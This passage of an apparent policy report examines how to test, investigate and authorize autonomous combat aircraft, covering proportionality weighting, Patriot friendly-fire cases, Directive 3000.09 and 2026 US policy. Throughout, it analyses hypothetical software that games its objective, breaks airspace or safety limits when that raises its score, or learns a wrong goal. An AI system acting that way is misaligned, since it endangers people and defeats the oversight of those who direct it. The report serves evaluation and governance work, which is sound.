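|---|---|---|---|---|
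| Variation in the simulations | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Comparison between the two measures | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| Difference from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The first two methods favor using the weapon in the first group of situations, and the third favors using it in the second. The ranking changes when the weight on force protection passes about 0.46. The law of war does not set a correct value for this weight.

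The method has a more serious problem as a legal test. It is meant to give less weight to factors that vary little, and Akay and colleagues give the example of casualties that stay high in every scenario. This makes sense for ranking options, because a factor that is the same for all of them doesn't help to rank them. But if every option would cause excessive harm, the law requires the attacker to reject them all. Akay and colleagues suggest that an autonomous weapon could use the same method to decide whether to fire, but it would then also need an absolute limit on harm.

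*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which concerns language models that advise commanders, calls benchmarks necessary but insufficient. They can show how a model tends to behave in controlled conditions, but even a good benchmark can't determine whether an attack is lawful or who is morally responsible for it.

### Rules that a machine can check

Some recent projects aim to check rules while a system operates. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering each AI system as a legal object tied to an identified person or organization. The system would carry a digital legal document, and software would check the document's clauses each time the system acts. The proposal deals mostly with AI agents in business, but it also considers treating a military mission plan as such a document.

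Some clauses, such as "no weapon release after 14:00", would have a fixed answer, while others, such as "no excessive harm", would require software to interpret their meaning. For an aircraft, the proposal's main benefit may be that it would record who gave the aircraft its authority and allow that person to revoke it, although revoking it in flight would still depend on the communications link.

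*AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA, a DARPA program that combines machine learning with automated reasoning, which derives conclusions by logical steps that people can verify. Such a system might come with a proof that it will never attack anything labeled as a hospital. But a learned network would probably still supply the labels, and the proof wouldn't show that they were right.

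Commanders will need training to set these limits well. At West Point, philosophy students are testing software that puts them in charge of human teams and autonomous weapons and gives their tactical decisions an ethical score, according to DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). The software covers what the weapons can and can't do before students have to delegate a task. The discussion after each exercise is probably more valuable than the score, which could encourage cadets to learn which decisions the software rates highly.

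### Could software obey the law better than people?

Arkin hopes that machines could follow the law of war more faithfully than soldiers do. Soldiers may shoot too early out of fear or shoot for revenge out of anger. Software has no emotions and no life to defend, so an air force could design an aircraft to be sacrificed rather than put a civilian at risk. The law requires feasible precautions, and more of them are feasible when nobody is on board. For example, a pilot under threat from a missile battery may have to fire at the most likely target and leave, while a CCA could fly closer to check the target first.

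There is also a legal argument on this side. The rules on precautions require an analysis that some lawyers think a machine may one day perform as well as a person, or better. The law also does not expect perfection from people, who make honest mistakes in war. In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that militaries can use autonomous weapons lawfully if a human authorizes their use and the weapons are properly designed and tested. But Coffey (2021), a US Army officer, points out in *Ethics* that the commission's 747-page report has little detail on what authorization and proper testing mean.

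The argument that machines don't fear for their own safety supports using uncrewed aircraft more strongly than it supports letting software decide to fire. A person who approves a CCA's attacks from a safe distance isn't in danger from the target either, and can let the aircraft take the same risks to get a better look. Designers can also accidentally reintroduce self-preservation by penalizing the loss of an aircraft so heavily that the software skips a second look at a van.

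A remote operator can still feel anger. A software governor could block an unlawful attack that an angry operator ordered, without having the power to start one itself. But removing emotion also removes pity, which can lead soldiers to hold their fire.

The best argument against autonomous firing concerns proportionality. Software may learn to estimate well how many people are in a van, but whether their deaths would be excessive depends on what the attack is for. Destroying a radar may matter little on a quiet day and a great deal an hour before a rescue helicopter has to fly past it. A commander can take that into account, refuse an attack that the approved table would allow, and answer for the decision afterwards. The software's objective contains only the comparisons that somebody thought of in advance, and war regularly requires others.

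Defenders of autonomous aircraft can reply that people have no formula for proportionality either, and that two experienced commanders may disagree about the same attack. This is a fair criticism of human judgment, but it doesn't give programmers a correct answer to encode. A more practical reply is to let the aircraft attack by itself only when its software predicts no civilian harm, so that it never has to weigh lives against military advantage. This could work for a radar alone in a desert if the recognition software were good enough.

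The enemy could defeat that rule by parking the radar next to an apartment building. The protocol forbids using civilians as shields, but the attacker's duties under it continue even when the enemy violates that ban. The commander would then want to relax the limit for some attacks, and someone would have to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the value of the radar.

For now, the safest arrangement is to let software refuse any attack but require a person's approval for any that may harm civilians. An air force that does this will forgo some lawful attacks, mostly when the enemy is jamming the link or the pilot is too busy to review them.

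## Testing the aircraft and finding the cause of a failure

An air force has to test the aircraft's objective, its safety monitor and the requirement that a person approve risky attacks together. Even if each is carefully designed, the air force may not know how the aircraft will behave when they are combined. When something goes wrong, it also has to find the cause, because a faulty camera and a bad objective need different fixes.

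### Scenarios with something to gain

Ordinary test missions reveal little about whether the software would break a limit or cause harm to achieve its goal. If an open route is just as good as one through closed airspace, a hundred flights along the open route don't show that the aircraft would stay out of closed airspace when crossing it would help the mission. Testers need missions in which the most effective action breaks a limit or harms something else.

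In the earlier example, the software took the detour around closed airspace when the radar was worth 100 points. It would switch to the shortcut if the detour's chance of success fell from 45 percent to below 40, or if the radar's value rose above about 111 points. A tester who saw only the detour might wrongly conclude that the software would never cross the boundary. Testers can check this without access to the reward by making the detour steadily more dangerous. If the aircraft starts crossing, the boundary is only a penalty, because under a hard constraint it would give up the attack instead.

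| At stake | Conflict in the scenario | What testers count |
|---|---|---|
| Safe flight | The best view of the radar requires a pass close to the pilot's F-22 | Passes within 500 feet, and the smallest distance |
| Law of war | The radar truck may soon drive clear of an apartment building, or may escape | Immediate attacks proposed without showing the pilot the option to wait |
| Operator's intent | Losing both decoys raises the chance of success, but the pilot needs them for the flight home | Decoys risked without asking the pilot |
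| Veto | A valley out of radio range offers a slightly better attack | Time out of contact beyond what the task requires |

Each scenario needs a control, which is the same mission without the conflict. If the aircraft still passes 300 feet from the F-22 when it gains nothing by doing so, the likely cause is poor flying or a wrong position estimate.

Testers should also measure mission success separately from violations. Suppose an old version of the software succeeds in 700 of 1,000 simulated missions and commits 4 violations, while a new version succeeds in 780 and commits 15. If a combined score gives 1 point for each success and subtracts 5 for each violation, the old version scores 680 and the new one 705, so the new version looks better even though it commits nearly four times as many violations. Testers still need to measure mission success, because an aircraft that never takes off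 would commit no violations.

People won't think of every conflict, but a computer can search for more. The search program varies the details of a mission, such as the angle at which another aircraft arrives or the moment the radio link fails, and measures how close the aircraft comes to breaking a limit. It then keeps altering the missions with the smallest margin, just as Feldt's search for carrier-brake software kept altering the best candidates. Some of the failures it finds will be errors in the simulator, so engineers have to check each one. A search that finds no failures is encouraging, but it covers only the details it was allowed to vary.

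Testers have to repeat the old tests on every new version of the software, which engineers call regression testing. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, reported that the Army's trial of one Patriot software upgrade began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013 with a second regression test. Regression testing is more important for learned policies than for ordinary code. A programmer who edits one rule can often tell which functions depend on it, but retraining can adjust a whole network, so a correction to how the aircraft approaches a target might change what it does when the radio fails. Testers should rerun every conflict scenario in simulation and add a new one for each failure they find in flight. They should also withhold some scenarios from the developers, who might otherwise train later versions to pass them.

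### Alignment as a condition for use

The US military rates new technology on a scale of Technology Readiness Levels, from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in operation. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that an AI system can reach level 7 (a prototype working in an operational environment) and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose five more criteria that a system should meet before anyone uses it: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness.

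Browne and Bailey define alignment as the degree to which a system's objectives, behavior and outputs are consistent with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that commanders set. For example, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to attack) must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires, and must not look for targets outside its authorization. Testers would run the system through many adversarial scenarios and fail it if it ever took or recommended a forbidden action. They accept that complete assurance is arguably impossible, so they expect programs to set a threshold instead, such as no violations of certain constraints in extensive testing. They also acknowledge that heavy constraints may make a system less effective.

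The criterion would be useful even before the first test, because it would require someone to list the forbidden actions, and others could then point out omissions. But the definition includes the system's objectives, while the tests observe only its behavior. An agent whose goal was to track the strongest transmitter would pass every test in which the enemy radar was the strongest, while an agent with the right goal but a bad camera might fail. The cause hardly matters when deciding whether to ground an aircraft, since a forbidden attack is unacceptable whatever caused it, but the repair depends heavily on it. The threshold also has little meaning until someone decides how many tests count as extensive.

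### How much a clean record proves

Suppose every flight has the same unknown probability p of a violation, and the flights are independent. The chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of p for which that chance is 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is close to 3/n.

| Clean flights | Highest violation rate per flight still allowed at 95 percent confidence |
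|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The ACE team made 21 test flights while developing its dogfighting agents. Even if all 21 had been independent flights by one fixed agent without a violation, the true violation rate could still have been as high as about one in eight flights. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flights without a violation, or more than four years at two flights a day. A single violation would raise the requirement to about 4,700 flights.

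Engineers reprogrammed the ACE agents almost daily, so the test flights did not all test the same version. If a version flew only once, without a violation, that flight rules out only violation rates above 95 percent. Flights by earlier versions also provide some evidence if the changes were small, but engineers have to judge how much weight to give them.

Test flights are rarely independent either. If 21 flights consist of seven setups flown three times each, and the software reacts the same way each time a setup is repeated, they provide about as much evidence as seven flights. The upper limit is then 35 percent.

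An enemy can invalidate a failure rate calculated from test flights. Suppose an aircraft fails only when another jet approaches from one unusual angle, which happens by chance in 1 of every 5,000 flights. The aircraft has a 55 percent chance of completing 3,000 test flights without revealing the fault, but an enemy who discovers the angle can use it on every mission. *Ready, Fire, Aim* (Browne, Harp and colleagues, 2025) cites KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level but lost more than 97 percent of its games against opponents using a strategy designed to exploit its weaknesses.

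Simulation can run far more sorties than flight testing can. Browne and Bailey expect that some systems will need thousands of simulated sorties, and a fast simulator could run 100,000. If none of them had a violation, the violation rate in the simulator would be below about 1 in 33,000. The rate in real flights could be much higher. If there is a 2 percent chance that the simulator omits something that would cause violations in 5 percent of real flights, that possibility alone adds 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000, to the expected rate, and another million simulated flights wouldn't reduce that amount.

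Real flights are therefore more valuable as a check on the simulator. Before takeoff, engineers can predict how near the aircraft will come to the F-22 at each moment, then compare the prediction with the measured distance. This gives testers thousands of measurements from a flight instead of a single result of clean or not clean. If the predictions are accurate for ordinary passes, the simulated near misses become more believable. As with Have Remy's simulated missile, the flights provide no evidence about anything they did not include.

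### Finding the cause

Investigators need good records to tell the possible causes of a failure apart. The aircraft should store its raw sensor data, the labels and positions the software derived from that data, the options it compared and their scores, the commands it issued, and what the operator saw and did.

Investigators can begin by comparing the software's estimate of the situation with the actual situation. If the estimate was wrong, they replay the event in a simulator with a correct one. Acceptable behavior in the replay suggests faulty perception, poor data or enemy deception, and the raw sensor data can help tell these apart. If the estimate was right, or if the bad behavior persists after the correction, investigators check whether the code followed its design, and then whether the harmful action raised the software's score. They also examine how people had set up and used the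 aircraft.

| Cause | Sign | Replay or test that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Misdirected goal | The software had the facts right, and the harmful action served its objective or a goal it had learned | Remove the gain, and the behavior stops |
| Faulty perception | The software mislabeled or misplaced something, or a sensor failed | Supply the correct label or position, and the behavior becomes acceptable |
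| Poor data | Errors cluster in conditions that the training data or stored databases lacked or got wrong | Correct or add the data, and those errors become rarer |
| Enemy deception | An enemy created the false signal or altered an object's appearance | Remove the false signal or disguise, and the error disappears |
| Ordinary software error | The output differs from what the design specifies for that input | Correct the code, and the same input gives the right output |
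| Human misuse | The system worked as designed, but people misunderstood its mode or used it in unsuitable conditions | Use the right mode or conditions, and the failure doesn't occur |

Many failures have several of these causes at once, and some are hard to classify in principle. If a single network turns sensor readings directly into steering commands, there may be no separate label for investigators to inspect. Suppose such an aircraft pursues a friendly warship because the ship has the strongest radar signal. Investigators can vary the signal's strength and confirm that the aircraft follows it, but there may be no clear answer to whether the network misidentified the ship or learned the wrong goal. In either case, the remedy is to train the network on missions where the strongest signal is friendly.

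### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot units shot down two friendly jets in 2003, and these cases are a good test of this method because several investigations examined them. On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery queried the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should have answered with a code, but received no reply. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

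The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq. If the battery's crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed its rules of engagement.

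In the case of the F-18, Hawley explains that the interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the jet instead.

| Cause | Tornado | F-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Misdirected goal | No sign that the software gained by hitting a friendly jet, but its criteria favored firing | No sign of it |
| Faulty perception | The software took a descending jet for a missile, and the IFF gave no reply | The radar showed a missile that wasn't there |
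| Poor data | Criteria not limited to Iraqi missiles, and missing IFF codes | No clear sign of it |
| Enemy deception | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Ordinary software error | The jet met the criteria as programmed | Possible, if the software should have rejected the false track |
| Human misuse | The Army had trained crews to fire early and trust the system | An officer gave an order without intending it to cause a launch |

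Faulty perception was the immediate cause in both cases, but the wrong label led to a launch because of the crews' training and the way they used automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the war in Iraq. It also noted that investigators often had too little data to determine the exact causes.

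The board's figures show why the mismatch mattered. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Two wrongful shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, although many of those flights never came near a battery. A system with that failure rate would have an 86 percent chance of completing 3,000 test sorties without shooting down a friendly aircraft. But because real targets were so rare, the two mistakes made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by American units. If the enemy had fired 1,000 missiles, the same two mistakes would have made up about 0.2 percent of engagements, and crews would have had much more reason to trust the software.

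Years earlier, a series of operational tests had shown the Patriot software misclassifying aircraft and missiles (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). The Army's software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. Hawley later wrote that similar incidents still happened in tests of upgraded software, particularly when events did not follow the test script. Tests of combat aircraft should therefore include events that neither the crew nor the developers know about in advance.

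Patriot applied rules that people had written, whereas the drone in Hamilton's story pursued a score. But somebody had chosen how broad to make those rules, and broad rules lead to more mistaken shots in return for fewer missed missiles. To that extent, the objective contributed to the Tornado's loss.

### The YFQ-42A crash

On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A Vengeance crashed shortly after takeoff. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics, its maker, traced the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and center of gravity (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). The company had designed this high-performance autopilot for the prototype, its president said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

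An autopilot needs the aircraft's weight and center of gravity to calculate how strongly the aircraft will respond to its controls. If the center of gravity is farther back than the value in the software, for example, a given movement of the control surfaces can raise the nose more than the autopilot calculated. The public accounts don't give the size or direction of the error.

An ordinary software error best explains the failure. There was no enemy, and nothing suggests that the autopilot gained anything by getting the weight wrong. If someone had loaded an incorrect fuel weight, the cause would instead be poor data or human misuse, but the company responded by changing the software. A safety monitor that relied on the same weight estimate could have made the same mistake.

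Flights resumed in May after a joint review with the Air Force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* quotes Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the program, as saying the program was set up to learn even from "failing forward". The Air Force prefers to take risks in testing rather than in operations, which is reasonable when nobody is on board. But the autopilot is part of flight autonomy, not the mission software, so the crash provides almost no evidence about whether the mission software pursues the right goals.

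### Are goals the main problem?

*Ready, Fire, Aim*, by the Air Force officers Browne, Harp, Byrnes and Maggard, argues that problems with perception, data and vulnerability to enemy tricks make autonomous combat aircraft unrealistic in the near term. It regards these problems as closer to insurmountable barriers than to technical hurdles, and it doesn't list misdirected goals among its main concerns.

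Browne and colleagues describe how a pilot's displays can show friendly aircraft as enemies, tracks where there are no aircraft, and empty sky where there is an aircraft. Experienced pilots can recognize when they don't understand the situation and look for more information. The AlphaDogfight agents and the agents on the X-62A avoided the problem because they received the opponent's position directly. Browne and colleagues also found that the Air Force had overstated one X-62A flight in a press release, claiming that nobody on board touched the controls for the entire flight, although the AI was active only for parts of it. The Air Force corrected the release after they asked about it.

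Real data on air combat is scarce. The officers count only two American shootdowns of crewed fighters since the late 1990s, in 1999 and 2017. Simulated data includes only what its designers already know about the enemy. As a warning, the officers cite software for detecting breast cancer whose accuracy fell from 93 to 70 percent when researchers moved it to a different hospital.

In one example of deception, tiny changes to radar images made software misidentify military vehicles up to 64 percent of the time. In another, Marines got past a DARPA surveillance system by hiding in a cardboard box or turning somersaults. Software often assigns high confidence to such mistakes, so requiring the aircraft to identify its target with 95 percent confidence may give little protection against deception.

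The officers think that keeping a pilot nearby to supervise doesn't solve these problems, because the pilot has to watch unreliable aircraft and an enemy who shoots down the pilot may neutralize several drones at once. They recommend that the Air Force buy only enough early CCAs for experiments, and hold back more autonomous aircraft until they perform well against all three problems in realistic conditions.

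The critics' case is strongest on perception. The two Patriot shootdowns killed three people, and both began with a false identification. The CCA missile firings in 2026 used digital targets, so they did little to address the criticism. The X-62A's infrared intercepts of a real T-38 addressed part of it, but a T-38 on a test range doesn't try to deceive the sensor, as an enemy would.

Some of their other claims are too strong. They write that self-driving car companies have yet to deploy fully autonomous vehicles successfully, but Waymo was already carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. They also claim that the most advanced algorithms can only regurgitate their training data in complex ways, but Heron's agent learned its head-on attacks through practice. Such practice still can't reveal an enemy weapon that is missing from the simulator.

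Heron's agent is also the best argument for taking goals seriously. It flew in a way that the training rules forbid even though it had perfect information and faced no enemy deception, so better sensors wouldn't have changed how it flew.

The accident record supports Browne and colleagues, but it comes mostly from systems like Patriot, which follow written rules and have little freedom to find unexpected ways of scoring well. So we can't tell from it how often a learned policy with more freedom would sacrifice something its designers left out of the score.

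Perception and goals also interact. Suppose software is 90 percent sure that a track is hostile. Waiting 20 seconds would settle the question but give a hostile aircraft a 15 percent chance of escaping. If destroying an enemy earns 10 points and hitting a friendly aircraft loses none, firing at once earns 9 points on average and waiting earns 7.65, so the software fires. If hitting a friendly aircraft loses 50 points, firing at once earns an average of 9 − 5 = 4, so the software waits, even though the sensor is equally good in both cases. A short delay like this might have saved the Tornado.

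Browne does take goals seriously, and in the readiness paper he and Bailey call alignment "arguably the foremost criterion". But the first CCAs need a person's approval to use their weapons, so a wrongful attack is probably more likely to result from a false label on the pilot's screen than from a flawed objective. Objectives will matter more as sensors improve and commanders leave more decisions to the software.

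An air force could estimate how many of its own aircraft's violations come from sensor errors and jamming by running the same conflict scenarios twice, first with exact data and then with realistic errors and jamming. If 1,000 missions produced 12 violations with exact data and 60 with realistic data, better sensors alone would probably not bring the number much below 12. Preventing the other 48 would require better information or an objective that favored checking again before acting.

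## Authorizing an aircraft for use

Government officials have to decide when an aircraft's test results are good enough to send it to war. In the United States, the main rules for that decision are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It sets conditions for designing, testing and approving lethal autonomous weapons, and some of these limit what a weapon may do in pursuit of its goal. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't ban such weapons, contrary to many news reports.

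### The directive's conditions

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of its rules, covers armed aircraft whether a person or software selects the targets. Experts told Breaking Defense that it clarified the older rules without adding major new limits.

The central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person can assess the situation and decide to send a weapon that then operates autonomously, so a person doesn't have to approve each attack. A pilot who approves every missile meets the requirement, but so may a commander who sends an aircraft out for an hour to destroy any radar it finds. The US government says the appropriate level varies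 with the weapon and the situation, so testers have no fixed standard to measure against.

The limits on time and area are easier to test. Tests must provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its attacks within a timeframe, an area and other limits consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it has to end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. An aircraft that has lost its link can't get that input, so it has to end the attack.

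These limits apply only to attacks, so they wouldn't stop a CCA from using up two decoys that the pilot needed for the flight home. A tester can check whether the aircraft respects a boundary or a deadline, but not whether it respects an intention that the commander never stated.

The directive also requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt, including an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", a phrase broad enough to include specification gaming. After the first full operational tests, the military must test further changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. Engineers must also show that they can quickly reprogram the software to correct unintended behavior. These two requirements are hard to meet together, because each quick correction creates a version with almost no test record.

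The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean avoiding risk by never attacking. In effect, this is a constrained optimization problem, but the directive gives no acceptable failure rate.

It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. This definition suits misdirected goals fairly well, because it covers a missile fired at a friendly warship whether the cause was a bad camera or a policy that had learned to track the strongest transmitter. It doesn't cover harm without the use of force, such as a near miss with the pilot's F-22.

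The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, are broader. They call for systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can switch off if they behave in unintended ways. Projects don't always follow the guidelines based on these principles. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions.

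### Which aircraft need senior approval

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

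Before development, these officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The directive lists target-selection logic as an example of what to examine. This requirement comes closest of any in the directive to a review of the objective. An official could use it to ask how many points the planning software deducts for endangering a bystander, and whether a valuable enough target would outweigh that deduction.

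Whether an aircraft needs this review depends on who selects the targets. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It doesn't need senior approval unless it also has a mode meant for autonomous use. The table applies these definitions to orders that designers might build an aircraft to accept.

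| Order | Category | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Attack this radar | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Attack the four jets in that formation | Semi-autonomous, because the operator has selected a specific group | Not required |
| Attack any radar of this type in the search area | Autonomous, because a type of target is not a specific group | Required |
| Shoot down missiles fired at my aircraft unless I stop you | Autonomous, with operator supervision | Not required, because of an exemption for defending crewed aircraft |

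A CCA that works as the Air Force describes would fall in the first two rows. Its software could find and identify targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator decided which ones to attack. The rules on design, testing and legal review would still apply, but senior officials would not have to examine how the software ranked targets or what it showed the pilot.

The exemption in the last row also covers supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden attacks. That description fits Patriot in automatic mode, which it was in when it shot down the F-18. A lack of time is a good reason to let software fire first, but it doesn't make the software's identification more reliable. Another exemption covers the defense of deployed drones and isn't limited to sudden attacks, so a supervised CCA defending another CCA might not need senior approval either.

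Under the directive, commanders may not modify or use a semi-autonomous aircraft in a way that requires senior approval until they have that approval. The second review must come before fielding. Fielding means operational use, not tests, exercises or experiments, so the Air Force could fly an autonomous weapon in an exercise before that review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make the reviews transparent, and noted that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. A later law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. The Pentagon must also report to Congress each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review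 of any particular weapon, so the public can't tell how often officials have rejected one or demanded a different objective.

### Changes to the American rules in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. By early December, three months after the deadline, no revised version was public, though the Pentagon may have completed one. By law, the Pentagon must tell the defense committees in Congress about any change within 30 days.

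The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires national security agencies to adopt only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that the system pursues given objectives. Controllability means that people can monitor the system and take corrective action.

Steerability could help with goal misgeneralization, but not if the designers chose a bad objective. The drone in Hamilton's thought experiment would count as steerable, since it pursued exactly the points its trainers gave it. The memorandum emphasizes whether the government can direct its AI more than how to check the directions.

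It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This should keep a supplier from changing an aircraft's tactics after the tests. It also means a supplier that finds a dangerous fault in wartime can't ground the aircraft by itself.

In April, the Pentagon had already quietly revised its instructions on choosing targets. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and described it in an article that NDTV republished. The document says that humans currently initiate actions. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

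A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the new chapter if the official meant current systems and the chapter describes later ones. The official didn't define a critical decision. The pilot could still approve every missile launch if AI initiates only a search or a change of route, but if it initiates attacks, a person's role changes from approval to supervision.

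The directive's 2023 text sets out how to approve weapons that attack without further human intervention. Its requirement for human judgment doesn't mean a human must be in the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service. The text therefore doesn't support another official's claim, reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the directive maintains that a human has always been in the loop.

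*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate draft of a defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law. The bill would also require a way for operators to stop an attack, records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central collection of reports on failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Liang also notes that the administration proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of DOT&E, the office that would have to check these systems.

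### Autonomous Warfare Command

In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters that would unite the military's scattered drone programs under a four-star officer. It was still a plan in early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and wants the command to start working by October 1.

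Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorization by law, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) argues that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress afterwards. It also argues that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation.

The command's approved mission emphasizes speed, scale and low cost. None of the milestones Vincent lists would change who reviews an autonomous weapon. The command could still greatly affect how designers choose objectives, because it would influence which aircraft the military buys.

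### Other governments and the UN talks

Britain's position is close to the American one. In 2022, its Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be live supervision or setting the system's limits in advance. The rule would help with a misdirected goal only if the person setting the limits had foreseen what the software might do.

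A paper China submitted to UN talks the same year came closer to the problem of goals. It described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn and expand their abilities beyond human expectations. Many analysts think a weapon would need all five features to count as unacceptable under this description. If so, adding an off switch would be enough to make it acceptable. A policy that learned a wrong goal in a simulator and then stopped learning would also fall outside the description.

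The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries. Countries meeting in Geneva in November 2026 failed to agree to negotiate binding rules. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), a group of government experts has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

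About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The UN conference decides by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Ukraine depends heavily on drones to defend itself, but LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that it was among the countries that supported or were open to a binding protocol.

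The mandate doesn't settle whether the new rules will cover objectives. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons could cover misdirected goals, but it would be difficult to apply because an aircraft that always tracks the strongest transmitter, for example, is predictable only to someone who has discovered that it does this.

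### How fast to approve

Hegseth argues that war is changing faster than the process that supports it (*Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, The Korea Times, 2026). Delay can kill people. In a September 2026 memo, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a new counter-drone system, and set a 10-day target for legal reviews of such weapons (*Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, ExecutiveGov). The memo doesn't apply to combat aircraft.

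The value of another month of testing depends on whether there is a war. Suppose a new version of a CCA's software would save one aircrew per month of combat. It also has a 10 percent chance of containing a fault that would kill two crews before anyone found it, and a month of tests would catch half of such faults. Testing therefore saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1 crews on average. In a war, a month's delay would lose one crew, so the air force should use the new version at once. In peacetime, testing is better unless the chance of a war in that month is above 10 percent. The chance of a fault is hard to estimate, and a program that skips tests has less evidence to go on.

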